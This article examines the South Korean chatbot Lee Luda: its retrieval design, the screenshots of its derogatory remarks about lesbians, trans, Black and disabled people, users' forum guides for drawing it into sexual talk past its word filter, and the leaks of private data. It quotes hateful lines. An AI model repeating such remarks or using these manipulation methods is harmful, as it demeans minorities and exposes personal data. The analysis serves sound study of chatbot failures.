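# The Lee Luda chatbot: hate speech, sexual abuse by users and the 2022 relaunch

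## The chatbot, its maker and its three weeks of service

Lee Luda (also romanised Iruda) was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female university student. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 and took it down twenty days later. By then, screenshots of Luda insulting lesbians, disabled people and other minorities had spread across the Korean internet, users had swapped advice on drawing it into sexual talk, and customers of an older Scatter Lab app had found out that the company had built Luda from their private messages. A rebuilt version, which works differently, followed in 2022. The newspaper JoongAng Ilbo calls the two versions Luda 1.0 and Luda 2.0.

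### The maker and its data

Scatter Lab was founded in 2011. *Identifying Issue Changes of AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Case and Its Implications* (Choi and Hong, 2021), a study from a state research institute, describes the company as a specialist in emotion analysis. Its earlier products tried to detect feelings in text. Text At analysed messenger chats in general, while Science of Love estimated how fond a couple were of each other from their messages on KakaoTalk, South Korea's most popular messaging app. The chief executive was Kim Jong-yoon, who was also a co-founder according to *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chae, 2021), an interview with him.

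These apps gave the company a large stock of recorded conversation, which few chatbot makers had. In *이루다 Overview*, a set of seminar slides from Hanyang University, Yoon (2023) explains that small talk is hard to automate because one message can have many acceptable replies, the context of a chat has no clear boundary, and recorded conversation is scarce. Scatter Lab had 10 billion Korean messages from KakaoTalk and another billion Japanese messages from LINE. Most accounts give 10 billion as the figure for Luda. Lee, in *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*, gives 100 billion, which looks like a translation error, since Korean writes 10 billion as "100억".

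### What kind of chatbot Luda was

Luda was a social chatbot, built for conversation itself rather than for a task such as changing an airline booking. Choi and Hong describe its purpose as emotional satisfaction through everyday talk with a character. Korea already had social chatbots such as *SimSimi*, which let its users teach it what to answer. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) traces *SimSimi* back to 2002.

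Such a program can produce replies in two main ways. A retrieval chatbot picks them from a large store of ready-made sentences. A model scores how well candidates from the store would follow the recent conversation, and the chatbot sends one of the best. A generative chatbot composes its reply word by word with a language model, so it can produce a sentence that nobody has written before. Some products, including the companion app Replika, mix the two methods.

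Luda 1.0 was a retrieval chatbot. It replied with fitting sentences from a database, whereas Luda 2.0 writes its own, JoongAng Ilbo reported after meeting Scatter Lab's staff in December 2022. Yoon classifies the versions the same way. Users could notice the difference because Luda 1.0 could not join in acrostics or in quizzes played with the first consonants of words, which require a new sentence each time. Most press reports of January 2021 do not make the distinction and say only that the AI had "learned" from couples' messages. But a retrieval chatbot can produce an offensive sentence only if that sentence is already in its database.

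Scatter Lab gave this system a persona, meaning a fixed character with an age, a sex and a manner of speaking. Luda was a 20-year-old woman. Kim wrote in a blog post, summarised in The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021), that the company was considering both male and female chatbots and that the female one came first because of the development schedule. This does not explain why she was 20.

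### Who used it

People liked the way Luda talked. The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021) attributes its appeal to the depth and natural tone of its replies and its command of social media acronyms and slang. Luda also picked up a user's style of speech, according to Choi and Hong. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, read hundreds of conversations that users had posted on a fan board. Some posters were deeply moved and treated Luda as a virtual but true friend who gave them empathy they did not get from other people. Others asked in their post titles whether Luda could really be an AI. People who post their chats on a fan board are not typical users, so the posts are evidence that such attachment existed, but not of how common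 it was.

Luda's audience grew fast. Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection*, an article of 10 January 2021, gives more than 320,000 users as of early that month, about 210,000 of them daily, and 70 million conversations in total. That is about 220 conversations per user within about two weeks, so "conversation" probably means a single exchange. For the whole run, The Guardian and Lee both give the usual figure of over 750,000 users, while Choi and Hong give about 800,000. Pulse's *Korea's controversial AI chatbot Luda to be shut down temporarily* (2021) gives only 400,000. Luda went offline the same week, so later growth can hardly explain the gap, and the lower number was probably out of date when it appeared.

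Most of these people were younger than the character they were talking to. Scatter Lab said around 85 percent of its users were teenagers and around 12 percent were in their twenties, according to *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics* (2021), a Korea Herald article on the web portal Daum. Lee writes in the Korea Times that over 80 percent were teenagers, which is consistent with the company's figure.

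### From launch to shutdown

Luda drew little news coverage at first. Scatter Lab opened a test version to 1,500 people on 15 June 2020 and launched the public service on 23 December. Choi and Hong collected news articles about Luda from Naver, the largest Korean portal. After they removed duplicates and very short items, six articles remained from the period up to 7 January 2021 and 340 from the next five days.

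On 30 December, a week after the launch, posts treating Luda as a sexual object appeared on Arca Live, a Korean forum site. By Friday 8 January there were enough such posts to make the news, and Kim responded on the company's blog that day. He wrote that he had expected this, because the firm's experience with earlier services made it obvious that people would treat an AI in socially unacceptable ways. Scatter Lab had blocked certain keywords from the start and kept adding those it had missed, but a keyword filter could not stop every improper conversation. Kim planned to turn the hostile messages into training material, with first results before the end of March.

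Kim also rejected the common comparison with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016. Internet users had deliberately coached Tay into using racist language, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Kim said that Luda would not learn from its conversations straight away, and that human labellers would first mark which language was acceptable.

His answer dealt with users' treatment of Luda, but within a day the argument had moved on to Luda's own messages. Choi's *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy* reports that on 9 January Lee Jae-woong, the founder of the portal Daum, posted a screenshot of Luda expressing disgust at lesbians and urged Scatter Lab to suspend the service. By 10 January, users of Science of Love were also complaining that their KakaoTalk conversations seemed to have leaked, including real names and bank account numbers, and a hashtag campaign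 called for an immediate stop. Scatter Lab replied that it had removed identifying details from the data, and apologised for not telling users specifically that it would use their messages in this new way.

On Monday 11 January, users of Science of Love opened a chat room to prepare a class action, Bu reports in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues*. The same day, the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, a non-governmental body, asked for the service to stop until the company had applied ethical guidelines. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), which enforces the country's privacy law, also began looking into the data with the Korea Internet & Security Agency. Lim reports in *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy* that Scatter Lab announced a temporary suspension that afternoon, apologised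 for the discriminatory remarks and promised to return after making improvements.

On 8 January Kim was still talking about first-quarter improvements. But on Friday 15 January the company said that it would discard Luda's database and its learning algorithms, according to The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021).

### When it went offline, and who took it down

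Reports disagree about the day of the suspension, mainly because the announcement and the shutdown fell on different days. According to Choi and Hong, Scatter Lab announced the suspension on 11 January and carried it out on 12 January. The first date is secure. Lim places the decision on the afternoon of the 11th, Pulse quotes a company statement from that Monday, and DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* gives the same date. For the second, a Vice report excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Korean Chatbot Luda Made Offensive Remarks towards Minority Groups* says the chatbot shut down on Tuesday the 12th. Lee dates the announcement to 12 January, probably conflating the two events. The stock phrase "after 20 days" fits both dates, since 11 January was Luda's twentieth day online and 12 January came twenty days after the launch.

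It is less clear when the regulator's inquiry began. Lim writes that the PIPC was looking into the case on 11 January, while Choi and Hong give the 12th. Lee (2021), in *South Korean AI developer shuts down chatbot following privacy violation probe*, a report dated 13 January, quotes the commission's spokesman as saying that it had opened the investigation "today". The PIPC may have made an informal check on Monday the 11th and opened a formal case a day or two later, which would fit all three reports, but none of them describes this sequence.

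Sources also disagree about who took Luda off Facebook Messenger. Nearly all name Scatter Lab. Chae's (2021) *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages*, in the Korea JoongAng Daily, says the company suspended the service. *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech*, an Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post, says the controversy forced the developer to take Luda offline. The Guardian wrote that Luda "was removed from Facebook messenger" and did not say by whom. Only JoongAng Ilbo, the Korean-language sister of Chae's newspaper, names Facebook. It wrote in December 2022 that Facebook had temporarily suspended Luda, and that this was why Luda 2.0 was available only on Nutty, Scatter Lab's own messenger app.

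The earlier version is much better supported. Several newsrooms reported it in the week of the events, and some quoted the company announcing its own decision. The Facebook version is a passing remark, made almost two years later to explain something else. It may still be partly true, because JoongAng Ilbo had just interviewed Scatter Lab, and Facebook could have blocked the chatbot's account after the company switched it off. The January 2021 reports don't mention such a block. On this evidence, Scatter Lab suspended Luda under heavy public pressure, and any action by Facebook remains unconfirmed.

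### Three separate complaints

People objected to Luda for three reasons, which many accounts conflate. The first was that Luda made derogatory remarks about minorities. The second was that users sexualised and abused it. The third was the origin of its data. People questioned whether those in the KakaoTalk chats had agreed to this use of their messages, and whether Luda was revealing names and addresses from them.

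Korean newspapers covered all three complaints. Choi and Hong used software to sort the 340 articles in their sample, from 8 to 12 January, by main topic. Of these, 81 were about the discriminatory remarks, 61 about sexual harassment, 112 about the data and 86 about the suspension. The software assigned each article only one topic, so the counts don't measure how often an article covered more than one complaint.

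Mixing the hate speech with the users' abuse changes who seems to be at fault. DW wrote that users had "effectively hijacked" the chatbot. The Korea Herald article on Daum went further and stated that users' interactions, including homophobic expressions, had fed the system, which would make the chatbot's remarks a product of the abuse. Four days earlier, however, Kim had said that Luda did not learn from its conversations in that direct way. In *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*, Oh instead attributes the hate speech, the leaks and the sexual manipulation to the use of private conversations for training. That is plausible for the leaks but explains the manipulation poorly, because users had to initiate it themselves. In *The Impact of Ethical Issues on Public Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, Kim and Kim (2021) treat these issues separately and call the hate speech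 against LGBT people the primary reason for the suspension.

At first, the authorities investigated only the complaint about the harvesting of personal data. Three days after the announcement, Chae pointed out that no official inquiry into the remarks had yet been reported.

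## The discriminatory remarks: what the screenshots show and how the system produced them

Nearly everything the public knows about Luda's derogatory remarks comes from screenshots of Facebook Messenger chats that users posted online. Newspapers quoted from these screenshots, usually no more than a line or two, and none of their reports draws on Scatter Lab's own logs.

### The remarks, group by group

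The most damaging remark was about lesbians. In a screenshot posted on 9 January by Lee Jae-woong, the founder of Daum, a user asks, "Why are you sensitive about lesbians? Why do you dislike them?" Luda answers, in Choi's translation, that it really hates "that", which seems "low-class" and gives it goosebumps. The Korea Herald quotes Luda as responding to words such as "lesbian" with "I really hate them, they look disgusting, and it's creepy". The Korea Times (Lee) quotes the remark as "I hate them, they are creepy". *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster* (Moon, 2021), in the Korea JoongAng Daily, reports that when a user asked about its attitude to lesbianism, Luda answered "I really hate it" and "It's disgusting".

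These are probably different translations of one or two messages. A report by the Yonhap news agency, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, traces the remark to a chat that one user captured. There is less evidence of remarks about gay men. According to the Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post, Luda said in one capture that it "despised" gays and lesbians. Pulse quotes Luda as calling homosexuals in general "disgusting" and "creepy", but other outlets quote the same two words about lesbians, so Pulse may be quoting the same capture as they are.

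When a user asked about trans people, Luda replied, "Yuck, I really hate them", according to TNW's *Chatbot shut down after saying it 'really hates lesbians'* (2021). Agence France-Presse quotes an angrier answer on the same subject: "You are driving me mad. Don't repeat the same question", followed by "I said I don't like them."

Agence France-Presse reports a screenshot in which Luda said it "hated" Black people. *"Les Dislike" "Black People Are Gross" AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy*, Buaeri's article in the business daily Asia Economy, quotes Luda as saying "they look creepy". TNW adds that Luda used a Korean racial slur, which the site does not print. All three leave out the exact wording of the user's question.

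The remark about disabled people is reported in two versions. Moon gives the question as "What would you do if you were disabled?" and the answer as "I'd rather die." Agence France-Presse reads it the same way. In Buaeri's version, a user asks, "What if someone is disabled?", and Luda answers, "They have no choice but to die." These are probably two readings of a single exchange. Korean often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so a translator has to decide whether Luda is talking about itself or about disabled people in general. Lee also reports that Luda called disabled people "wrong", but doesn't say what the user had asked.

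Several remarks concerned women. Moon reports that when a user asked, "Do you mean women's rights are not important?", Luda replied, "I personally think so". According to Agence France-Presse, Luda described the people behind the #MeToo movement as "just ignorant" and added, "I absolutely scorn it." Lee and Buaeri both report that Luda called the seats for pregnant women on public transport "disgusting".

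### What the screenshots leave open

Counted generously, these come to about a dozen distinct remarks. The count covers only replies that a user captured and posted and that a journalist then chose to quote. Dividing it by Luda's 70 million "conversations" by early January gives roughly one in six million, which is worthless as an estimate of how often Luda wrote such things.

The selection of screenshots could make discriminatory remarks look more or less common than they were. Cho and colleagues warn that users of the fan board chose which screenshots to upload and that some types of conversation may be missing as a result. A companion paper by Cho, Kim and colleagues, *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (2022), describes people who run trials on a chatbot and then post the responses to show off. Such users have a reason to post the most shocking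 reply they can get. A user hurt by a remark might have closed the chat without posting it. Measuring the real rate would have required a random sample of Luda's replies, which only Scatter Lab was in a position to draw.

The number of press reports doesn't help either, because the 13 listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 106* all cover the same affair and borrow from each other. TNW took the remark about lesbians from Yonhap, and The Guardian relied on Yonhap and The Korea Herald.

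Most screenshots also leave out the earlier messages. In Lee Jae-woong's, for example, the user's question makes sense only if Luda had already reacted badly to the subject or if the user wanted to suggest that it had, and the visible lines fit either explanation. Luda's replies depended partly on several earlier messages, so the missing ones could have changed the answer.

Anyone can edit a screenshot, and Scatter Lab has claimed that people did. In August 2021 the company told the Korea JoongAng Daily that about 20 captures had been controversial and that 19 of these were "either manipulated or mosaics", according to Chae's interview *Lee Lu-da 2.0*. The company was answering a question about personal data, so it probably meant captures that seemed to show names and addresses rather than discriminatory remarks. "Mosaic" is also the usual Korean word for pixelation, and blurring a name does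 not make a capture fake. When the interviewer turned to the offensive comments, the company did not dispute them and talked about better data labelling.

### The apology and the "childlike AI"

The company's behaviour in January is the best evidence that the remarks were real. Scatter Lab had the logs and an obvious interest in exposing a hoax, but on 11 January it said, in Yonhap's wording, which TNW and The Guardian quote, "We deeply apologize over the discriminatory remarks against minorities." It added that the remarks did not reflect the company's thinking and that it was working on upgrades to keep them from recurring. In an email to the Korea JoongAng Daily, which Chae quotes, it promised to improve the service "so that she won't make those comments in the future". This response makes it very unlikely that all the screenshots were invented, though it doesn't authenticate every image.

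Before the apology, Scatter Lab defended itself. The Guardian reports that the company claimed to have taken every precaution against language that conflicted with South Korean social norms. Scatter Lab also publicly called Luda a "childlike AI" that had only just started talking to people and would find better answers through trial and error.

A child who says something cruel may learn from the reaction, but Luda 1.0 did not learn from users' reactions while it was online, so the comparison with a child is misleading in this important respect. Luda picked its sentences from a set that the company had stored before the launch, and a user's disgust at a sentence did not remove it from the set.

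### How Luda 1.0 chose a reply

Scatter Lab used its customers' messages for two purposes, according to *South Korea*, a summary of the privacy regulator's findings by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. It trained the language model on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from 600,000 people, so that the model could identify plausible replies. It put another 100 million messages, all from women in their twenties, into a response database, from which Luda selected its replies. The regulator's decision addresses whether the senders had agreed to this.

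When Luda wrote "I really hate it", a real woman had very probably typed that sentence, or one very close to it, to somebody she knew. In the 2021 interview, the newspaper asked whether the old Luda had repeated its database exactly. The company answered about privacy, saying it had removed all letters and numbers from the data (presumably Latin letters, since removing Korean ones would leave nothing).

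Yoon's slides describe the four-step design that Scatter Lab had reached by 2020, after a prototype modelled on Microsoft's XiaoIce.

1. The system takes the recent conversation, up to ten turns, and passes it through Dialog-BERT. This is a version of Google's language model BERT that Scatter Lab trained on chat messages alone. The output is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the conversation is about and where it has got to.
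2. It compares these numbers with the embeddings of the stored sentences and retrieves a shortlist of close matches. An older method in the slides relied on shared words. With embeddings, a sentence can make the shortlist without having a single word in common with the user's message.
3. A selection model reads the conversation together with each sentence on the shortlist and gives the pair a score for how well the sentence would work as the next message.
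4. Luda sends a sentence with a high score.

Yoon illustrates the scoring with a harmless example in which a user asks what to have for dinner. "How about jjajangmyeon?" (noodles in black bean sauce) gets 0.9, an excited "me too!" gets 0.6, and a hesitant "Well…" gets 0.01, so Luda suggests the noodles.

The training examples determine what the score measures. Scatter Lab trained the matching model to predict whether a sentence could come next and whether it would be a good reply. For the selection step, it also used human ratings labelled "SSA" in the slides (sensibleness and specificity average), a measure that Google researchers proposed for their chatbot Meena in 2020. Raters decide whether a reply makes sense in context and whether it is specific to that context. "I don't know" makes sense in nearly any context, so it scores badly on specificity. An insult can score well on both. If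 anything, a system tuned this way will tend to select a firm opinion over an evasive answer, even when evasion would be better, as it often is when a stranger asks a chatbot about lesbians.

Scatter Lab cleaned the response database. According to Yoon's slides, it removed duplicates, low-quality sentences and sentences that did not suit Luda's persona. The slides do not list hateful sentences, but Yoon states at the start that they leave out the company's abuse policy, so the omission is only weak evidence that the company left such sentences in. The company did have a list of banned words.

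### An example with invented scores

Suppose a user asks Luda, "Why do you dislike lesbians?" The table shows five sentences that might be in the database. The sentences, their origins and the scores are all invented.

| Stored sentence | What the original writer was discussing | Score for fit | Word filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence with a slur for gay people | A neighbour | 0.94 | Blocks it |
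| "I just can't stand it, it makes my skin crawl" | A cockroach in the kitchen | 0.91 | Lets it through |
| "I don't dislike them, who told you that?" | A boyfriend's parents | 0.77 | Lets it through |
| "Hmm, hard to say" | Plans for the weekend | 0.15 | Lets it through |
| "I'm on the bus, ten minutes" | A date | 0.02 | Lets it through |

The slur fits best, but the filter catches it. Luda therefore sends the sentence about the cockroach, which scores well because it gives the user the requested reason for disliking something. No step in this procedure checks whether the reply is decent, and the user sees a chatbot say that lesbians make its skin crawl.

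To catch such remarks, a filter has to check the user's message and the candidate reply together. A longer list of banned words would not solve the problem, because to block the cockroach sentence Scatter Lab would have had to ban "can't stand" or "skin", and Luda could then no longer complain about insects or horror films. A human reviewer reading the database line by line would also approve the sentence, because it is offensive only as a reply to that particular question. The company made the same point in the 2021 interview, saying that a sentence like "I don't like that person" is not discriminatory in itself but can become so in context.

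Another, simpler weakness of Scatter Lab's word list was that the banned words came from a pilot of about six months with some 2,000 people (Choi and Hong put the number of testers at 1,500). By the company's count, 820,000 people then talked to Luda, about 400 for every tester. The company conceded in the interview that the list had been insufficient and said there were "so many ways to tempt AI" into discriminatory remarks.

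### Prejudiced messages or leading questions?

TNW attributes the remarks to Luda's training data, which it says gave the chatbot a tendency towards hateful language. Scatter Lab said much the same. According to Moon, the company's position was that Luda only passes on what it has heard when a user brings up a subject that involves prejudice. The company later confirmed that the language came from its original data. This is literally true, because Luda 1.0 could send only stored sentences, but the women who wrote those sentences weren't necessarily expressing prejudice.

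Hardly any of the replies in the published screenshots name the group they insult, so the user's question could have turned an ordinary sentence into hate speech. Choi's version of the answer about lesbians reads "I really hate that (homosexuality)", and the reporter appears to have added the word in brackets to explain "that". "Yuck, I really hate them", "I'd rather die" and "I personally think so" are all things that people write to friends about exams, ex-boyfriends or food. The line about trans people, in which Luda complains of hearing the same question again, may mean that the user kept asking, or it may equally be one side of an old argument about something else.

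The racial slur is different because the word itself names its target. If TNW's report is accurate and Luda sent it, someone had written that word in a private message and Scatter Lab's filter had missed it. It would be strange if a collection this large contained no such messages. Even if only one message in 100,000 were openly hateful (a hypothetical rate), 100 million messages would include 1,000 of them.

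Some of the users' questions clearly pushed Luda towards discriminatory answers. "Why do you dislike them?" presupposes the dislike, and a scoring model will rank replies that accept the premise higher, since most people answer such a question that way. Simply agreeing with "Do you mean women's rights are not important?" is enough to cause a scandal. The data probably also favour agreement in general, because people who are fond of each other tend to agree in their messages. This last point is an inference from the type of data, and nobody seems to have tested it on Luda 1.0, for instance by asking the same question in a friendly and a hostile form and comparing the answers.

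But leading questions can't explain all of the remarks. "What would you do if you were disabled?" is blunt, but it doesn't suggest an answer. Moon's question about lesbianism was also open, at least as the article paraphrases it, and a study of posted chats found that Luda sometimes raised controversial content unprompted. Even if every question had been leading, that would be a poor defence of the product, because teenagers often ask each other leading questions and a chatbot for teenagers has to cope with them.

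The two explanations are compatible. The database had to contain the sentence, and in most of the known cases the target came from the user's question. It is unclear what proportion of the remarks were already hateful when a person first wrote them. Scatter Lab could have found out by searching the database for the sentences in the screenshots and reading the original conversations around them. If it did, it did not publish the result, and by August 2021 it said it had erased the database.

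### Did users teach Luda to hate?

Another explanation is that users taught Luda its prejudices while it was online. Asia Economy's *[In-Depth Look] 'Iruda' and Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, a newspaper column, describes Luda as a deep-learning chatbot that learned from its conversations with users, and says that some of them exploited this. The Korea Herald put the phrase "taught hate speech" above its report on Kim's blog post. The AI Incident Database then used the phrase as a supporting snippet in its classification of the incident.

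Kim's blog post of 8 January contradicts this. He wrote that Luda would not "immediately" learn from its conversations, which on its own could mean that it learned from them after a few days, but he also described the retraining as still in preparation. Luda went offline within days of the post, so on his account Scatter Lab did not retrain Luda 1.0 on live chats during its three weeks of service.

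Kim was defending his product, but there are decent reasons to believe him here. He took this position a day before the screenshot about lesbians became a national story. Blaming trolls for corrupting the chatbot would then have suited the company better, but Scatter Lab still said that the remarks did not come from users' chats during the service. The regulator's findings are consistent with this. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, the messages in both the training data and the response database came from KakaoTalk through the company's earlier apps.

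Two things about Luda did change in response to users, which may be why so many people thought they were teaching it. Scatter Lab kept adding to its list of banned words, though this could only remove replies. Within a single chat, earlier messages also affected later replies, because the system based each reply on up to ten turns of the conversation. A user who spent a few minutes steering the conversation would see Luda's answers shift and could reasonably call this training, but the effect did not carry over to anyone else's chat. Lee reports that users boasted online of having "trained" Luda, but they were talking about sexual conversations.

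Nearly every report on Luda compares it with Microsoft's Tay. Moon and Choi both recall that when someone asked Tay whether it was a racist, it answered that this was because the person was Mexican. Microsoft blamed trolls who had attacked the bot while it was forming its replies from its interactions with people on Twitter. Kim admitted he did not know exactly how Tay worked, but he assumed it had learned directly from users.

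If that is right, the comparison with Tay fails on the point people usually use it to make. Tay's users could add material to the system, and what one group taught it could reach everybody, whereas Luda's users could only bring out what was already there. Someone who had asked Luda the same questions on its first day online, before any troll had found it, could have received the same answers.

TNW's looser comparison, that both chatbots reproduced human prejudice from their data, is more convincing. In both cases, hostile users also quickly found weaknesses that the company's precautions had missed. The two chatbots needed different remedies, however. Kim's plan to put labellers between users and the training process was a sensible protection against what had happened to Tay, but it could not remove the 100 million messages from which Luda was already choosing its replies.

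## How users treated the chatbot: a study of 639 posted conversations

On 8 January 2021, the day before the screenshot about lesbians spread and Luda's prejudices made the news, it became widely known that people on internet forums were trading accounts of sexual talk with the chatbot. The Korea Herald mentions posts on several boards that promised to explain how to turn Luda into a "sex slave", with screenshots as proof. Choi reports an internet user's complaint that people called Luda degrading sexual names and advised each other on how to get it to talk about sex despite the banned words. Oh, writing four years later, describes the posts as guides and says they appeared on forums whose users were mostly men.

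These accounts agree, and two quote from the posts, so there is little doubt that the posts existed. Their number is much less clear, because Choi writes only of "numerous" posts and none of the three accounts includes a count of the posts or the people who wrote them. A few dozen enthusiasts could have written everything the newspapers describe.

### Kim's reply

In his blog post of 8 January, Kim Jong-yoon said that he had expected the abuse and admitted that the word filter could not stop all of it. DW quotes him as saying that Luda would need time to "properly socialize". This makes sense only as a reference to his plan to train Luda on the hostile messages, since users would not behave better because the chatbot had matured.

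Oh criticises the company for publishing a defensive statement instead of suspending the service, and for not changing the conversation algorithm until users pointed out the hate speech. Kim's own account is compatible with this, as it describes the retraining as still to come.

Critics also said Scatter Lab had invited the harassment by making Luda a young woman. Lee Jae-woong, whose screenshot started the row over lesbians, wrote on Facebook that a woman of that age easily becomes a target of sexual harassment in Korean society. He argued that developers who had kept this in mind would have chosen a different age and gender (quoted in The Korea Times, 2021). Kim maintained that people swear at and sexually harass an AI in much the same way regardless of the user's gender or the AI's.

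Kim's claim that male chatbots get as much abuse as female ones could be tested by giving the same chatbot a male persona and comparing the messages it receives. Scatter Lab had no male Luda at the time, and Kim cited experience without giving figures. He also didn't address Luda's age, which Lee had objected to along with its gender. Oh adds that the company's pictures showed a slender girl with big eyes and flawless skin, in crop tops and baggy jeans. Even if Kim was right, this character could still have attracted more abuse than a plainer one. Kim had expected sexual harassment, so the choice of persona is harder to excuse as an oversight.

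### How the researchers collected and sorted the posts

The best public evidence on what users did comes from the Lee Luda Gallery, a board on DC Inside, a Korean forum similar to Reddit. Cho and colleagues, four researchers in linguistics and human-computer interaction, downloaded posts from 1 to 8 January 2021 and kept those with a screenshot of a chat. An organisation that supports data-driven social science paid for the work. The researchers state that it had no financial link to the companies that developed or advertised Luda.

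The researchers then removed chats with other assistants, screenshots of other people's conversations, heavily blurred images, single messages, and images that showed only one side of the exchange. They also removed repeatedly posted screenshots and any that looked fake, though without Scatter Lab's logs they could only judge this by eye. That left 639 conversations, each with its post number and the title the user had given it.

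Three of the researchers labelled the conversations by subject and by what the user was trying to achieve. They judged the subject from the screenshot alone, and mainly from the user's messages. To judge the purpose, they also read the title of the forum post, since a user who seems affectionate in the chat may say there that it was an experiment. They revised their guideline over four rounds of discussion and relabelling, then labelled all 639 conversations again without consulting their earlier labels.

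### What the conversations were about

| Subject | What the annotators included | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat between friends | Everyday talk of the kind people have with friends or family | 178 | 27.86% |
| Romantic talk | The user expresses affection as a partner, or asks Luda out | 89 | 13.93% |
| Sexual perversion or harassment | Lewd messages to Luda or about people around it | 89 | 13.93% |
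| Hate speech or social issues | Insults against groups, and controversial politics or history | 61 | 9.55% |
| Ice-breaking | Introductions and simple games | 55 | 8.61% |
| Other | Anything unclear or outside these categories | 167 | 26.13% |

About one in seven of the posted conversations was sexual by the researchers' definition, which is a lot for a chatbot whose users were mostly teenagers. But friendly and romantic conversations together made up 41.79 percent, compared with 23.48 percent for the two hostile categories. People who knew about Luda's users only from newspapers would probably have expected more hostile conversations than friendly and romantic ones.

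The sexual category is broad because the researchers classified conversations by the user's language and ignored Luda's apparent consent. Harassment between people usually depends on whether the recipient wants the attention, but a chatbot has no wishes for an annotator to consult. Luda often answered offensive sexual remarks as if it enjoyed them, which is unsurprising because it chose the best-fitting sentence from messages written by young women, many of them presumably to their partners. If the researchers had gone by Luda's reactions, they would have classified many of these chats as romance. Their label records what users typed, not whether typing it wronged anyone.

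The 9.55 percent figure covers conversations with either hate speech or controversial topics. The researchers grouped the two because either could embarrass the chatbot if the conversation became public, so some of these 61 chats may contain a political argument and no hate speech. The figure is also a poor measure of how often Luda itself made derogatory remarks, because the annotators looked mainly at the user's side.

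### What the users wanted

| Purpose | What the user was doing | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | Talking without any sign of an experiment | 314 | 49.14% |
| Technical test | Checking Luda's abilities, for instance with typos, images or repeated messages | 114 | 17.84% |
| Test on social issues | Drawing out Luda's opinion on a controversial subject | 72 | 11.27% |
| Dating simulation or taming | Making Luda submissive, or steering it towards sexual or emotional satisfaction | 64 | 10.02% |
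| Test with hate speech or harassment | Saying something hateful or sexual to see how Luda reacts | 54 | 8.45% |
| Test for private information | Trying to get addresses, account numbers and the like | 21 | 3.29% |

Nearly half of the users were simply talking to Luda. Among those testing it, the largest group wanted to know how well it worked. Some sent the same sentence repeatedly, and others checked whether it remembered what they had told it.

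Annotators labelled a tenth of the posts as taming, meaning that the user worked towards a particular kind of response, usually over a longer stretch of chat. This was the behaviour closest to what the newspapers had described. The annotators classed a lewd remark made just to see what would happen as a harassment test. Most of the sexual conversations had one of these two purposes.

Some conversations could fit more than one category. In one, a user orders Luda to stop being a feminist and insults feminists in general, and Luda agrees with nearly everything. The annotators classified it as a test on social issues, but it could equally be classified as taming, because the user is also making a female character submit.

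It is impossible to tell from these numbers how many people set out to make Luda say something hateful. The guideline excludes such attempts from the category of hate speech or harassment, which has 54 tests. The closest figure is the 72 tests on social issues, which include leading questions of the kind that produced the most notorious screenshots, but also milder questions about politics.

Cho and colleagues found that hostile conversations usually involved some form of testing, while friendly and romantic ones usually did not. They conclude that many hostile users treated Luda as an object to exploit and play with, whereas people who saw it as a companion followed the ordinary manners of human conversation. This is plausible, but their method itself produces some of this pattern. Under the annotation guideline, an inappropriate turn in an otherwise normal chat was very likely a test, so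 a user who was crude out of habit could have been counted as a tester.

### How far the annotators agreed

All these labels are judgments, so it matters whether different people reached the same ones. A simple percentage of matching labels would flatter the annotators, because people who sort posts into six boxes at random will sometimes choose the same box. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

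kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cho and colleagues report 0.648 for the subject of the conversation and 0.604 for the purpose, and call both moderate.

The published shares make it possible to convert these kappa values roughly into percentages. Annotators who assigned the subject labels at random, in the proportions shown in the table, would agree about 20 percent of the time. A kappa of 0.648 therefore means that two annotators agreed in about 72 percent of cases, since (0.72 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) is 0.65. For the purpose labels, they also agreed in about 72 percent of cases. But nearly half of the conversations had the label "no test", which raises the chance agreement to about 30 percent, so the same rate of agreement gives a lower kappa.

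Annotators agreed more about which conversations were sexual than about which were taming. Sexual conversations have a kappa of 0.808, among the highest in the study. If one annotator called a chat sexual, a second would have done so about 83 percent of the time. For taming, kappa is only 0.558, and the second annotator would have agreed about 60 percent of the time. The figure of 13.93 percent for sexual talk is therefore fairly reliable as a description of these posts, but another team could easily have put taming a few points above or below 10.02 percent.

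High agreement doesn't prove that the annotators were right, either. All three could have made the same wrong guess about a user's motives, and they couldn't ask the user.

### Unprovoked remarks and sincere romance

In some of the study's conversations about hate speech or social issues, Luda brought up the controversial content first, although the user had no intention of testing it. These users wrote on the forum that they were astonished. The researchers do not say how many such cases they saw, but even a few show that Luda sometimes produced such content without being provoked.

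The researchers' other paper on the same posts gives an example. A user asked Luda to say something on behalf of AI. Luda told him not to give it orders and threatened to cut off his tongue if he did it again. He posted the exchange and asked the forum whether Luda was always like this. Luda 1.0 could send only stored sentences, so somebody had probably written that threat to a friend as a joke.

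Luda could also reveal personal data. Some users who mentioned everyday things, such as an address for ordering chicken, received what looked like private information in reply. A number of them had not been looking for it, but others had, and a few of those presented the result to the forum as though Luda had given the information willingly.

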